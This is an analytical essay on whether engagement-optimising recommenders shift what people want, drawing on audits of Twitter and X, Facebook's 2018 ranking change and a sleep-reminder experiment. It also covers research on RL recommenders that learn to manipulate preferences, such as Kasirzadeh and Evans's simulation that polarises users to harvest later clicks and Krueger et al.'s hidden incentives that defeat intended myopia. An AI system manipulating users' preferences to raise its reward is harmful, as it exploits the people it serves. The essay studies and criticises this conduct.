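Designers can let users say what they want in their feed, as the system described in *Shape Your Feed* (2026) does. In a test on American and Canadian adults that lasted several months, complaints about disliked content fell and consumption in areas new to the user rose by 0.16%. Users could also choose the targets of influence paths. Hou and colleagues mention helping users to achieve "specific goals" as a possible use of their method, and its mathematics would be the same if a listener who had always wanted to like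 jazz chose the target.

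## How can optimising engagement produce effects nobody planned?

An influence path starts with a target that somebody picked, but most recommenders people use every day have only a metric to raise. The best argument for calling their effects accidental is that a company can raise the metric in good faith, with no view about what people should watch or want, and still change what they do watch and want.

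### Crisps and salad

Kleinberg and colleagues introduce their mathematical model of how platforms misread their users with the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the host could have refilled it without this worry.

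Each user in the model has an impulsive side and a considered side, and the considered side's preferences count as the real ones. After each video, the impulsive side may simply carry on to the next. If it doesn't, the considered side decides whether to stay. The model needs four numbers:

- q is the probability, after each video, that the considered side still wants more.
- p is the probability that a video tempts the impulsive side into watching another, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".
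- v is what a video is worth to the considered side while it still wants more.
- W is what the user would get from doing something else.

On average, the considered side wants 1/(1 − q) videos. The user then watches another p/(1 − p) on impulse, and each of these costs W and gives nothing back. So, on average,

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

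Suppose that a wanted video is worth 2 and that doing something else is worth 1. The other numbers here are also invented:

| Version of the app | Wanted videos | Unwanted videos | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Better videos | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| More tempting videos | 10 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| Far more tempting videos | 10 | 12 | 0 (user quits) | 0 |

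Better videos and more tempting ones both lengthen the session from 10 videos to 15, so an A/B test on session length can't distinguish them. Yet better videos raise the user's benefit by half, while more tempting ones halve it. If the company keeps making its videos more tempting and changes nothing else, sessions keep growing and are longest when the user gets no net benefit. Beyond that point, a visit would leave the user worse off. In the last row that loss would be 2, so the user stays away, and the company sees its most engaged user suddenly go "cold turkey".

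In this model, if the more tempting videos are also more enjoyable, benefit and session length can rise together for a while before they diverge. A company looking only at session length wouldn't know when that had happened.

The model assumes a well-meaning company, but it doesn't measure how much real viewing is unwanted. It also keeps users' tastes fixed, so it explains how a company could take too much of people's attention by mistake, but not how it could change what they like. Finally, it assumes the company has only behavioural data, which has become a weaker excuse since YouTube and Facebook began asking users what they thought of what they saw.

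Users could try to correct the mistake by refusing to click on things they'll regret. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, extends the model to work out when this is worth doing. Suppose a listener wants calm music for work but also loves a singer whose songs are distracting. Skipping the singer steers the software toward calm music, but the listener gives up some enjoyment now. Only listeners who look far enough ahead will find the sacrifice worthwhile, and the rest end up with whatever holds them longest. An extra click to signal disinterest makes this much easier, even if it is a slight nuisance. That is a good argument for buttons like X's "not interested", provided the company gives them enough weight.

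### An audit of Twitter

Testing whether a real platform makes this mistake requires data on both what its ranking selects and what users say they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) collected both from 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, then mixed the two sets and asked the person about every tweet.

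The tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking expressed more anger than those in the date-ordered set, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD). The SD is a unit based on how much the answers vary, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is moderate. The gap in anger was wider for political tweets alone (0.75 SD). The political tweets it chose were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side (0.24 SD each), and they left readers feeling worse about their political opponents (0.17 SD).

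Overall, people preferred the ranked tweets slightly, by 0.06 SD, but they liked the ranked political tweets 0.18 SD less than the political tweets in date order. Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. For politics, the ranking seems to have favoured what people responded to over what they said they wanted, much as Kleinberg's model would predict.

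Readers reported that the ranked tweets made them feel happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected the tweets to increase happiness and reduce the other three emotions, because platforms test whether users come back.

Milli and colleagues also re-sorted each person's tweets by what that person said they wanted to see. The new order reduced anger and hostility, but mostly by removing tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. So ranking by stated wishes instead of engagement could have its own unplanned effect of showing people more of what they already agree with. However, the study re-sorted only about twenty tweets per person, half of which the engagement ranking had chosen.

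Later studies have mostly found the same gap. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), people chose which values their feeds should favour, and the resulting order of posts was uncorrelated with the order in the engagement feed. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared the posts that 715 Americans saw on X in autumn 2024 with those people's answers to a values questionnaire. Posts from the accounts they followed reflected their values fairly well, but X was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with those values.

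Replies are the likely explanation. People mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with, but they also replied to things that annoyed them. Replies were only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but they seemed to have an outsized influence on the ranking. The senior researcher, Michael Bernstein, said in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that platforms misread all of this activity as a desire for more. Someone who argues with a politician's post then sees more posts like it.

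An experiment on the social network Bluesky makes it harder to believe that the companies behind the rankings in these studies wanted the anger. Bluesky lets outsiders write their own feeds, and William Brady's team built one that ranked posts by predicted engagement. For eight weeks around the 2024 American election, they randomly assigned 2,000 users to this feed, a date-ordered one, or one designed to limit the influence of extreme users. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that the engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the date-ordered feed before the election, and nearly 80% more afterwards. The researchers had no advertisements to sell, and they designed their ranking to predict engagement, not to find outrage. However, they suspected that this increase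 would happen, which is a reason to think that companies could have foreseen it too.

The people on Bluesky didn't post, like or share differently as a result, at least over two months. The ranking changed what they saw and how hostile they thought other people were, but this is not evidence that it gave them a taste for outrage.

Outrage may not be good for business. In a six-month experiment with nearly 10,000 volunteers on Facebook, Reddit and X, Jonathan Stray's team tested five alternative rankings meant to reduce hostility. According to Stafford's *Another algorithm is possible*, engagement fell on Facebook and Reddit but rose on X, and nobody knows why. If calmer posts can keep people on X at least as engaged, anger there looks more like a by-product than something the platform needs. Some effects of ranking are harder to attribute to engagement. In *The political effects of X's feed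 algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found that switching to X's ranked feed moved people's opinions in a conservative direction, but comparing two feeds can't show whether anyone at X wanted that.

### Learning from behaviour the system caused

A feedback loop can narrow what people consume even if their tastes never change. In a 2018 simulation, Allison Chaney and two colleagues gave each simulated user fixed tastes and retrained the recommender on choices it had already influenced. The users' choices became more alike, but the users were no better off.

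Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, mathematically analyse a recommender whose designers assume that tastes stay the same, an assumption built into many standard methods. But in their model, each recommendation pulls the user's taste a little towards the recommended item. The pull weakens over time, because early experiences tend to matter most.

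The software estimates the user's taste from their ratings, then picks an item at random, with better matches more likely to be chosen. A setting called *a* controls how strongly it favours those matches. When *a* is zero, every item has the same chance, so the software only explores. When *a* is very high, it recommends its best guess almost every time.

Take a listener whose taste is 60% jazz and 40% rock, and suppose the software has estimated this correctly. The probability that it recommends jazz is

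exp(0.6a) / (exp(0.6a) + exp(0.4a))

If a is 1, the software recommends jazz 55% of the time. That is less than the listener's present taste for jazz, so the recommendations weaken that taste, and the model predicts an eventual taste of 50% for each genre. If a is 4, the software recommends jazz 69% of the time, which strengthens the listener's taste for it. The software then recommends still more jazz, and the process settles at about 98% jazz. With the same a, someone who started at 40% jazz would end up at about 98% rock.

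With two genres like these, everyone ends up with the same taste wherever they started if a is below 2, but small initial differences grow into large ones if a is above 2. An engineer choosing the value of a would probably be thinking about how often to try something new, and might not know that this threshold exists.

The software's estimate also ends up matching the listener's taste in both cases. An engineer who checked its predictions would find them accurate and could honestly believe the system had identified an existing jazz fan, even though it had partly created the listener's taste for jazz.

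Lankireddy and colleagues describe several earlier models with similar results. In one from 2021, news recommendations with less randomness were more effective but also polarised readers' opinions more. Like the tests of Bi's influence paths, these models assume a rule for how recommendations affect people, so they show only that tastes could drift without a plan, not that they do. Unlike Bi's software, which used its rule to reach a target, the software in these models changes tastes without taking the rule into account. A system that optimised over many visits might learn to exploit the rule, but tastes can drift in this way even if it doesn't.

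### When creators adapt

Milli and colleagues point out that the date-ordered tweets in the Twitter audit weren't a neutral baseline. If people have learned to write the kind of tweets the ranking promotes, their followers will see angrier tweets even in date order, and the audit will understate the ranking's influence.

Facebook's switch to "meaningful social interactions" in 2018 is the best-documented example. Mark Zuckerberg said the change was for people's well-being, citing research that suggested interacting with friends was better for them than passively reading or watching. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. Haugen's leaked documents, which the Wall Street Journal reported on in 2021, suggest another motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined during 2017, which worried the company. A score built on comments and reshares could serve both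 motives.

Publishers and politicians soon noticed which posts the new score favoured. Jonah Peretti, then chief executive of BuzzFeed, warned Facebook in 2018 that divisive posts were doing unusually well and that his staff felt pressure to make more of them. Political parties in Europe complained too. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Facebook's own researchers also warned that the ranking was having unhealthy effects on news and politics.

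Facebook's software produced this result only because thousands of people who wanted votes or readers each worked out what the formula rewarded and supplied it. Many of them disliked what they were doing, but a party that stayed positive would have lost ground to one that went negative. The effect was clearly emergent, because nobody had specified it and few of those involved seem to have wanted it.

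The company's response is harder to excuse. By 2020 it had stopped favouring posts likely to be reshared in long chains, but only those about politics and health. When staff proposed extending this change to other public posts, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but didn't want to adopt it if it meant losing many meaningful interactions, according to an internal note that the Journal quoted.

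### The sleep reminders that kept people awake

In the spring of 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to persuade users to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short, friendly videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. The platform promoted the campaign as social responsibility and also ran it as an experiment. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* reports the results.

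From 29 April to 6 May, the platform added a small bonus to the reminders' ranking scores for a randomly chosen 10% of users, but only between 1 and 5 a.m. Each user's bonus ended after they were shown one reminder. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. A typical user's feed contained about 400 videos a day, so the campaign directly changed at most 0.25% of it.

Late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%. Only 18% of the treatment group were shown a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group, so the effect on those users must have been much larger. The researchers estimate that the reminder nearly doubled their late-night use. They call the effects unusually large for such a slight change, and the estimate does seem high for a single video of less than thirty seconds. But users who never opened the app at night showed no difference, which suggests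 that the randomisation worked.

Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign ended. Overall use stayed up by 0.8 to 1% for about six weeks, then returned to normal.

The researchers think the reminders gave the recommender new evidence about viewers' tastes. A viewer might enjoy celebrity videos but have an early history that gave little sign of it. The software would then hardly ever show them one, so it would gather almost no evidence that its estimate was wrong. The researchers call this an "inaction zone", where the evidence is too weak to change the recommendations. The bonus put a celebrity video in the feed anyway, which they call "forced exploration". When the viewer watched it, the software updated its estimate, and after the campaign it went on recommending more of what it now predicted the viewer would like.

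The recommendations changed as this account predicts. Over the next eight weeks, games took up a 3.9% larger share of recommended videos than in the control group, anime 2.5% and sport 1.3%. Books lost 2.4% of their share and current affairs 1.3%. Categories that had tended to appear alongside celebrity videos in people's feeds gained the most. Celebrity entertainment itself gained only 0.6%, which is a little harder for this account to explain.

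Other explanations fit less well. The effect outlasted the campaign, which it shouldn't have done if people had merely stayed up to enjoy a favourite actor. People also watched a larger share of what they were shown in almost every category, which the researchers attribute to better choices within each category. If the reminders had worked like advertisements for celebrity videos, the increase should have been especially large for related videos. The researchers can't rule out that the campaign made people fonder of the app in general, but viewing of live streams, which the feed's ranking doesn't control, stayed the same, and this counts against that explanation.

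Another of their tests is weaker than they suggest. They expected recommendations to change most for people who had been getting a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the software's predictions about them would be least certain. The estimates roughly follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are too small to be statistically significant.

If the researchers are right, the recommender learned about tastes that people already had. Their model keeps each viewer's taste constant and changes only the software's estimate of it. So the experiment is strong evidence that a recommender can take more of people's attention against its operators' stated aim, but not that it changed anyone's tastes. Some viewers may have grown fonder of games after eight weeks of extra ones, but we can't tell from viewing figures. The viewers weren't necessarily better off either, because someone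 can like the videos and still wish they had gone to sleep.

### Measured and kept

A critic can accept all of this and still argue that the effects stopped being accidental once the companies measured them and kept them. After years of A/B tests, the critic would say, everything in the product is there because it raised engagement, so the fact that nobody planned the effects begins to seem like a technicality.

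The philosopher Elliott Sober distinguished selecting for a property from selecting things that happen to have it. In his example, a child's toy sorts balls by size. The smallest balls are all green, so only green balls reach the bottom, but the toy selects for smallness. A company that ships whatever raises visits may similarly end up with features it never looked for, and it can't intend an effect that its tests don't reveal. An A/B test may show that visits rose by 1% without showing that people were angrier.

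Unlike the green paint, anger is often the reason people reply, so a ranking that rewards replies selects for it. This makes the result more predictable than the word "accident" implies, but it doesn't make it intended, because the ranking formula can select for anger without anyone having chosen that.

Once people learn that a system is having an effect they didn't plan, they have to choose whether to let it continue. After the study of X appeared, Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, wrote that "we were aware that angry replies were causing people to see more". He said X had changed the ranking the month before to favour predicted replies to friends' posts by a factor of fifteen, and that this had cut "ragebait" by an order of magnitude, as 404 Media reports. If so, X was willing to reduce the anger, which suggests that anger was never the aim. But it would also show that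 X was able to reduce it substantially, and Bier didn't say how long the company had known before it acted.

Facebook did less with its warnings. Zuckerberg would accept a wider fix only if it didn't reduce interactions by much, so by Bratman's test the company intended the interactions. Whether it also intended the anger depends on how far the anger can be separated from the interactions. Facebook would presumably have been glad to get the same number of comments from contented people. But angry comments counted toward the score, so protecting the score meant protecting some of the anger. The anger is therefore closer to a means than the lost sleep of a viewer who stays up late. Lawyers may not need to settle the point if knowledge is enough for liability.

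The Chinese platform, by contrast, couldn't easily have known beforehand that its reminders would keep people up. No platform can claim that now that the results are public. The researchers suggest that companies could use such campaigns to discover unmet demand, though they admit that this conflicts with the aim of getting people to bed. A company that repeated the campaign for that reason would be using sleep reminders to increase use of its platform.

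## Can a recommender learn to change what people want without being told to?

The Chinese platform's recommender probably discovered tastes that its viewers already had. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, believes that recommenders also create tastes. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he considers an algorithm that maximises click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what it shows them. Russell says the solution for such an algorithm is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", because it can more reliably choose items that a predictable user will click on. He thinks that people with more extreme political views are more predictable, and that the algorithm therefore learns to push people towards the extremes. He lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

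Russell's account goes further than the drift that Lankireddy and colleagues describe, in which the software does not account for its own influence. In his account, the software gets clicks by changing people's tastes, although no engineer asked for this. His argument needs a small correction, because someone who ignores every recommendation is perfectly predictable but of no use to the company. Predictability helps only if people reliably click on something the software can supply.

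In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), Zach Freitas-Groff, writing as zdgroff, accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave like this, but he doubted that any existing system did and asked for evidence. He argued that changing people is hard, so an algorithm's gain from doing it would be too small to distinguish from noise, and much smaller than the gain from showing people what they already want to click on. He also distinguished changing people's preferences from informing them, as in the Ethiopian jazz example. An algorithm may well learn to introduce people to YouTube channels whose other videos they will click on, but this needn't change what they want.

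One person who replied to him thought this distinction was weak, since a viewer who becomes an ardent anarcho-capitalist after a run of videos has both learned things and come to want different things. Another offered a simpler explanation of extreme recommendations, which is that people click on extreme content. An algorithm that optimizes only for the next click will show it to them, and they may become more extreme as a result. To choose between the explanations, this commenter suggested asking whether training would still produce a system that recommended extreme content if that content had no effect on how predictable people were. The commenter guessed that it would.

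That question works like Bratman's test, in that we take away the effect on preferences and see whether the recommendations change. We can do this without first deciding whether software can intend anything.

### Ten days of clicks

The answer depends on how far ahead the system looks. In reinforcement learning, the software starts from a state, such as a record of what the user has recently seen and clicked. It picks an action, which here is a recommendation, and receives a reward, such as a click. By trial and error, it learns a policy, meaning a rule for what to recommend in each state. Engineers decide how much future rewards count by setting a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1:

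total = reward today + γ × reward tomorrow + γ² × reward the day after + …

If γ is 0, the system optimizes only for the next response. The closer γ is to 1, the more weight it gives to later responses.

In an invented example, a user clicks on A with probability 0.6 and on B with probability 0.5. The probability for A never changes, but each time the user sees B, the probability that they will click on it next time rises by 0.1, up to a maximum of 0.9. The system makes one recommendation a day for ten days.

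| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Each of days 5–10 | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| Always B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 8.0 |

A myopic system keeps showing A, because A is the better choice on day one and remains so as long as the user doesn't see B. A system that counts all ten days equally shows B from the start. The two totals tie at 1.8 clicks on day three, and after that B is ahead. With these numbers, even a system that discounts future clicks heavily shows B, as long as a click tomorrow counts for a little more than half as much as a click today (γ above about 0.52).

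The objective counts clicks and contains no term for preferences. Yet the system that maximises it over ten days makes the user want B much more, and the same system would show A if B had no effect on the user. So Russell's argument is sound for a system with a long enough horizon and enough data to discover the effect.

The more slowly people change, the longer the period over which the system must count clicks. If each showing of B raised its rate by 0.01 instead of 0.1, the totals wouldn't tie until day 21, and a system that counted only a week of clicks would never start showing B. The example also leaves Freitas-Groff's other point unresolved, because the numbers would be the same if B were a channel the user was always going to like and was slowly getting to know.

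### Getting there by accident

Suppose that a myopic system shows B twice, perhaps because its engineers have it try random items now and then. The user's rate for B rises to 0.7. Once the system has updated its estimates, B is the better choice for the next click, so it switches to B and stays there. The user's rate for B ends up at 0.9, as it did with the system that planned for ten days.

This is drift, because the myopic system never picked B for the sake of later clicks and would have gone on recommending A without the two chance showings. A month later, the user's clicks would look the same under either system. The difference is visible only at the beginning, when the planning system recommends B even though A would get more clicks that day. A random trial also loses clicks, but the system would make it whether or not tastes responded. To show that a recommender had learned to change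 what people want, one would need to find it giving up clicks now for the sake of a change that brings more clicks later.

### Hidden incentives

A myopic system can still cause drift, and *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that it is harder than it seems to guarantee that such a system won't plan. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's data that the algorithm itself causes. It can be harmless or even intended, as when a collision alarm leads a driver to avoid the predicted crash. A news recommender can raise its accuracy by predicting better, but also by changing its readers' interests or driving away the readers who are hard to predict.

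They call an incentive "present" if acting on it would improve the system's performance, "hidden" if the learning method gives the system no way to learn to act on it, "revealed" if the system could learn to act on it, and "pursued" if the system does act on it. For the myopic system, the incentive to switch to B is present but hidden.

Krueger and colleagues tested several methods on a very small game, in which the software plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating loses half a point now but gains a whole point in the next round. A learner that maximizes only its immediate score should therefore defect every time, and simple myopic learners nearly always did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the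 learners often cooperated. Each learner was still myopic, but those that happened to cooperate scored higher over time, so the training copied them.

Another test had no such selection, but a standard method called Q-learning, with its discount factor set to zero, still cooperated 80–90% of the time in three out of five runs. It tended to repeat its previous move, so it wrongly credited its latest cooperation with points it had earned by cooperating in the round before.

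They also built a toy news service. Showing a topic in the top position increased a reader's interest in it, and readers who liked the top article came back more often. Over 20 trials, population-based training made predictions more accurate, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further, and the readership usually collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps. It caused more change than ordinary training alone only in systems that were more than 60% accurate. In less accurate systems it caused less change, which suggests that a system has to predict fairly well before it can find the incentive to change readers' interests.

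The automated searches for ranking weights that Google and LinkedIn have described loosely resemble population-based training, though they adjust only those weights rather than copying whole models. Even if each ranking were myopic, such a search could favour weights that happened to make people's tastes easier to serve. A/B tests also select between versions, but most are too short to favour versions that change tastes slowly.

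As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried rotating the learners among copies of the environment, so that none would benefit from its own earlier investment. This reduced cooperation in the game to nearly the level of the simple learners, but it didn't work in the news service.

### Showing the left the right

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) studies systems that are meant to look ahead. In its example, two students, Alice and Bob, have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because his friends were in the photographs. The recommender has identical records for them, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Users' interests therefore affect the reward even though they appear nowhere in the data, and the software can increase its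 reward by changing those interests without having any representation of them.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" if a recommender can increase its reward by influencing those interests. They say the recommender "exploits" it if, in some situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations didn't affect preferences. This formalizes the question that the commenter put to Freitas-Groff. But the definition is a little too broad, because it also covers the myopic system that has drifted to B, which would show A if B's rate had stayed at 0.5.

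Their simulation shows something more like planning. A recommender makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One of the five kinds of user, the "strong left" user, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on an article of either other kind. Whenever partisan users see an article from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on articles from their own side rises, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule, in much simplified form, on research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation.

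They trained the software by Q-learning and ran it 10,000 times on each user. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session recommending centrist and left-wing articles to identify the type of user. In the second quarter, it mostly recommended right-wing articles, which these users seldom clicked on. In the second half, it collected clicks on left-wing articles from users who were now more left-wing. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not use this strategy on centrists, because nothing it could recommend would change their clicking. The same pattern appeared with types of user that were not included in training.

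Drift can't explain the software's sacrifice in the second quarter, but that sacrifice gained the software very little. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared it with a crude rule that recommends at random for the first third of the session and then sticks with whichever source has done best. The rule collected a similar number of clicks. They find it worrying that the software kept learning to polarise people when a harmless policy would have done about as well, and they are right that a company couldn't count on getting the harmless one. But the result also gives some support to Freitas-Groff, who thought that the gain from changing people would be small, because it was small even in a world that the researchers had designed to make it possible.

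### Would your other self have liked it?

Any recommender influences people, so a company that wanted to avoid manipulating them would need to know which influence to avoid. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) propose comparing the tastes people develop with the tastes they would have had otherwise.

"Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems" doesn't try to define a good change in taste, but defines a few "safe shifts" that it more or less trusts and treats anything far from them as suspect. One safe shift is no change from the user's starting tastes. The other is the change that would occur if the user saw random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender. The method then takes the items that people chose under the real recommender and estimates how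 much those same people would have valued them with the safe tastes. If a system has turned a jazz fan into a devotee of prank videos, the videos score badly by the fan's old tastes, even though they score well by the new ones.

The test used simulated users whose tastes start out similar and can change. Some tastes make users' choices less random, so a recommender gets more engagement by shifting users toward them. The table gives average scores over a session, and the penalised system was trained on the scores in all three columns at once.

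| System | Value by the user's current tastes (engagement) | Value by starting tastes | Value by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system got the most engagement, with items that users' earlier selves would on balance have disliked. The myopic system moved people in the same direction, but less. The penalty worked, but it reduced engagement by about 30%, to less than the myopic system achieved. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight. After Facebook's retreat over posts "bad for the world", it is hard to imagine a company accepting it voluntarily.

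A real company can't observe its users' tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from 7,500 simulated histories of recommendations and choices. The model ranked the systems correctly but overrated the unpenalised long-horizon one, putting the sum of that system's three scores at 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33. They could measure this error only because the users were simulated and their true tastes were known.

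Both baselines are also debatable. If we judged by starting tastes, someone who learned to love jazz from good recommendations would count as harmed. And watching random videos all day isn't a natural way to live. Carroll and colleagues concede that their list of safe shifts is incomplete, so using it will penalise some harmless systems.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, suggest capping influence instead of penalising it. Their "bounded influence" rule compares a user's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline policy. It limits both the gap at any time and the sum of the gaps over the whole period. They describe the first limit as controlling the speed of change, but as written it controls the distance from the baseline.

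In the ten-day example, the baseline would be a system that always shows A, and the click rate for B would measure preference. Always showing B produces a gap of 0.1 on the first day, rising to 0.4 by the fourth, and the daily gaps add up to 3.4 over ten days. If the largest permitted gap is 0.2, the system can show B only twice. It then has to go back to A, although the user now prefers B. The gap of 0.2 also remains, so it counts against the total allowance every day even though the system has stopped influencing the user.

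Kanwal and Tran don't specify the baseline, the measure of distance or the size of either limit. They say the right baseline depends on the setting, and for an educational system it might be a human tutor. The cap would also have to apply to each user separately, because Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender pushed left-leaning users further left and right-leaning users further right, which might hardly change the average.

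### What the simulations leave out

Like the tests of influence paths, all these studies rely on a rule that researchers wrote for how recommendations change people. Krueger and colleagues emphasise that the change in their news service happens "by construction", and Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which the software would act on its incentive. Such studies can show that an ordinary objective is enough to make influencing people worthwhile for the software, that a learning method can find that strategy, and that switching off long-term planning may not prevent it. They can't show that real people follow the rule, or that the gain from changing people's preferences is large enough for a deployed system to detect among everything else that affects clicks. They also can't show how often this happens. Three years after *Human Compatible*, Russell and his co-authors wrote that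 the degree to which manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice "has yet to be measured".

### How far ahead real systems look

Freitas-Groff's doubts would be decisive if all deployed recommenders were myopic. Many were when Russell wrote, but YouTube was already testing one that wasn't. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes a live experiment in which engineers replaced the recommender's estimate of immediate engagement with an estimate of engagement over a fixed number of days.

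YouTube has since put a long-horizon system into regular use. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, report that it ranks videos on the page where people watch, on the home page and in Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. For each video, the system estimates "lift", which is how much more the company can expect from a viewer who clicks on it than from one who leaves the page without clicking. The estimate includes what the viewer goes on to watch later. If a click on a video leads on average to 40 minutes of satisfying viewing over the next few days, and leaving the page leads to 30, the lift is 10 minutes. (These figures are invented.) The system then ranks videos by

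[P(click) ÷ (P(click) + P(leave))] × lift

In A/B tests lasting weeks, the first version improved YouTube's measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.21% over the old formula, and a refinement added 0.66%.

This system does choose recommendations to maximize its total reward over time, so the claim that real recommenders never plan ahead is out of date. But its training data cover only the past few days, so it presumably can't learn from effects that take longer to appear. It also has only about 10,000 adjustable numbers, which makes it unlikely to learn a strategy as elaborate as the one in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, though it could still learn that clicks on some topics tend to lead to more viewing than clicks on others. Wu and colleagues define the reward as people's satisfaction with what they watched, not simply the time they spent watching. A system with that reward has an incentive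 to make people easier to satisfy, which may be less sinister than making them click but is still a change in what they want.

Facebook has used reinforcement learning to decide whether to send people notifications. According to *Horizon* (2018), its older models predicted whether someone would click on a notification, while the new one compares the long-term value of sending it with that of dropping it. The model is rewarded for interactions and activity on Facebook and penalized for each notification. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications* (2022) describes a similar system at LinkedIn that spreads non-urgent notifications, such as colleagues' work anniversaries, over days or weeks. These systems act on attention and have little to do with taste. A longer horizon can also be good for users, since a system focused on the short term would have kept sending the extra notifications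 that lowered engagement in Facebook's year-long test.

Most of the recent published work on long horizons comes from video services, and the horizons vary a good deal:

| System | What it looks ahead to | Result of a live test |
|---|---|---|
| *RecoMind* (2025), on a video streaming platform | The rest of the session | 15.8% more watches of at least ten seconds than a one-step system |
| *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), at Pinterest | Whether people return to a saved image within a day or a week | Up to 1.4% more clicks on such images |
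| *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025), at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou | The whole relationship between a viewer and a creator | Watch time up 0.131%, weekly retention up 0.021% |

Pinterest's system predicts the delayed response to a single image, looking a week ahead, but doesn't plan a sequence of recommendations. It could therefore favour images that bring people back, but it couldn't show them something unpopular today to prepare them for something else tomorrow.

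Kuaishou also judges its systems over short periods. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a one-week test of a new recommender on the company's main feeds, in which engineers tracked time in the app and a seven-day measure of use. For Kuaishou's search results, *SaFRO* (2026) describes a simulator that predicts whether a user will return the next day. Engineers use it because they can't observe actual long-term retention when they test a method on old data. If the simulator doesn't model slow changes in taste, causing them won't raise a system's score when engineers use the simulator to choose between systems.

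Designers of audio recommenders show the most explicit interest in lasting change. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) says that recommenders are often optimised for short-term measures even when people use them for years. It describes an alternative that combines predictions of whether a user will briefly engage with, say, a podcast and how strong a listening habit they will form with it. The designers hypothesise that recommendations contribute to long-term satisfaction by fostering these habits. The engineers have built this hypothesis into the software, so it doesn't have to learn that habits matter. They are aiming for repeated listening, and any change in the kind of podcast the listener likes is incidental.

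Deployed systems look ahead, but mostly over a session, a few days or a week. They would largely be unable to plan changes in taste that take months, though they could still cause such changes without planning them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) also describes reinforcement learning as brittle and sensitive to its settings, and notes that it can settle on a poor policy without any sign that something is wrong. A recommender may therefore have an incentive to change what people want but fail to learn how.

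Noise is a weaker objection than it was in 2021. Kuaishou's engineers could detect a 0.021% change in retention because they tested the system on a fifth of an enormous user base. An effect too small to notice in one person can be clear across millions, and software that learns from all of them might exploit it.

The reported gains in watching, satisfaction and return visits don't show how the systems achieved them. RecoMind's improvement came within single sessions, so better sequencing is a more likely explanation than new tastes. The cause of gains over a week or more is harder to determine. In *User Manipulation in Recommender Systems*, Carroll (2023) was still asking whether real systems would act on their incentive to manipulate users.

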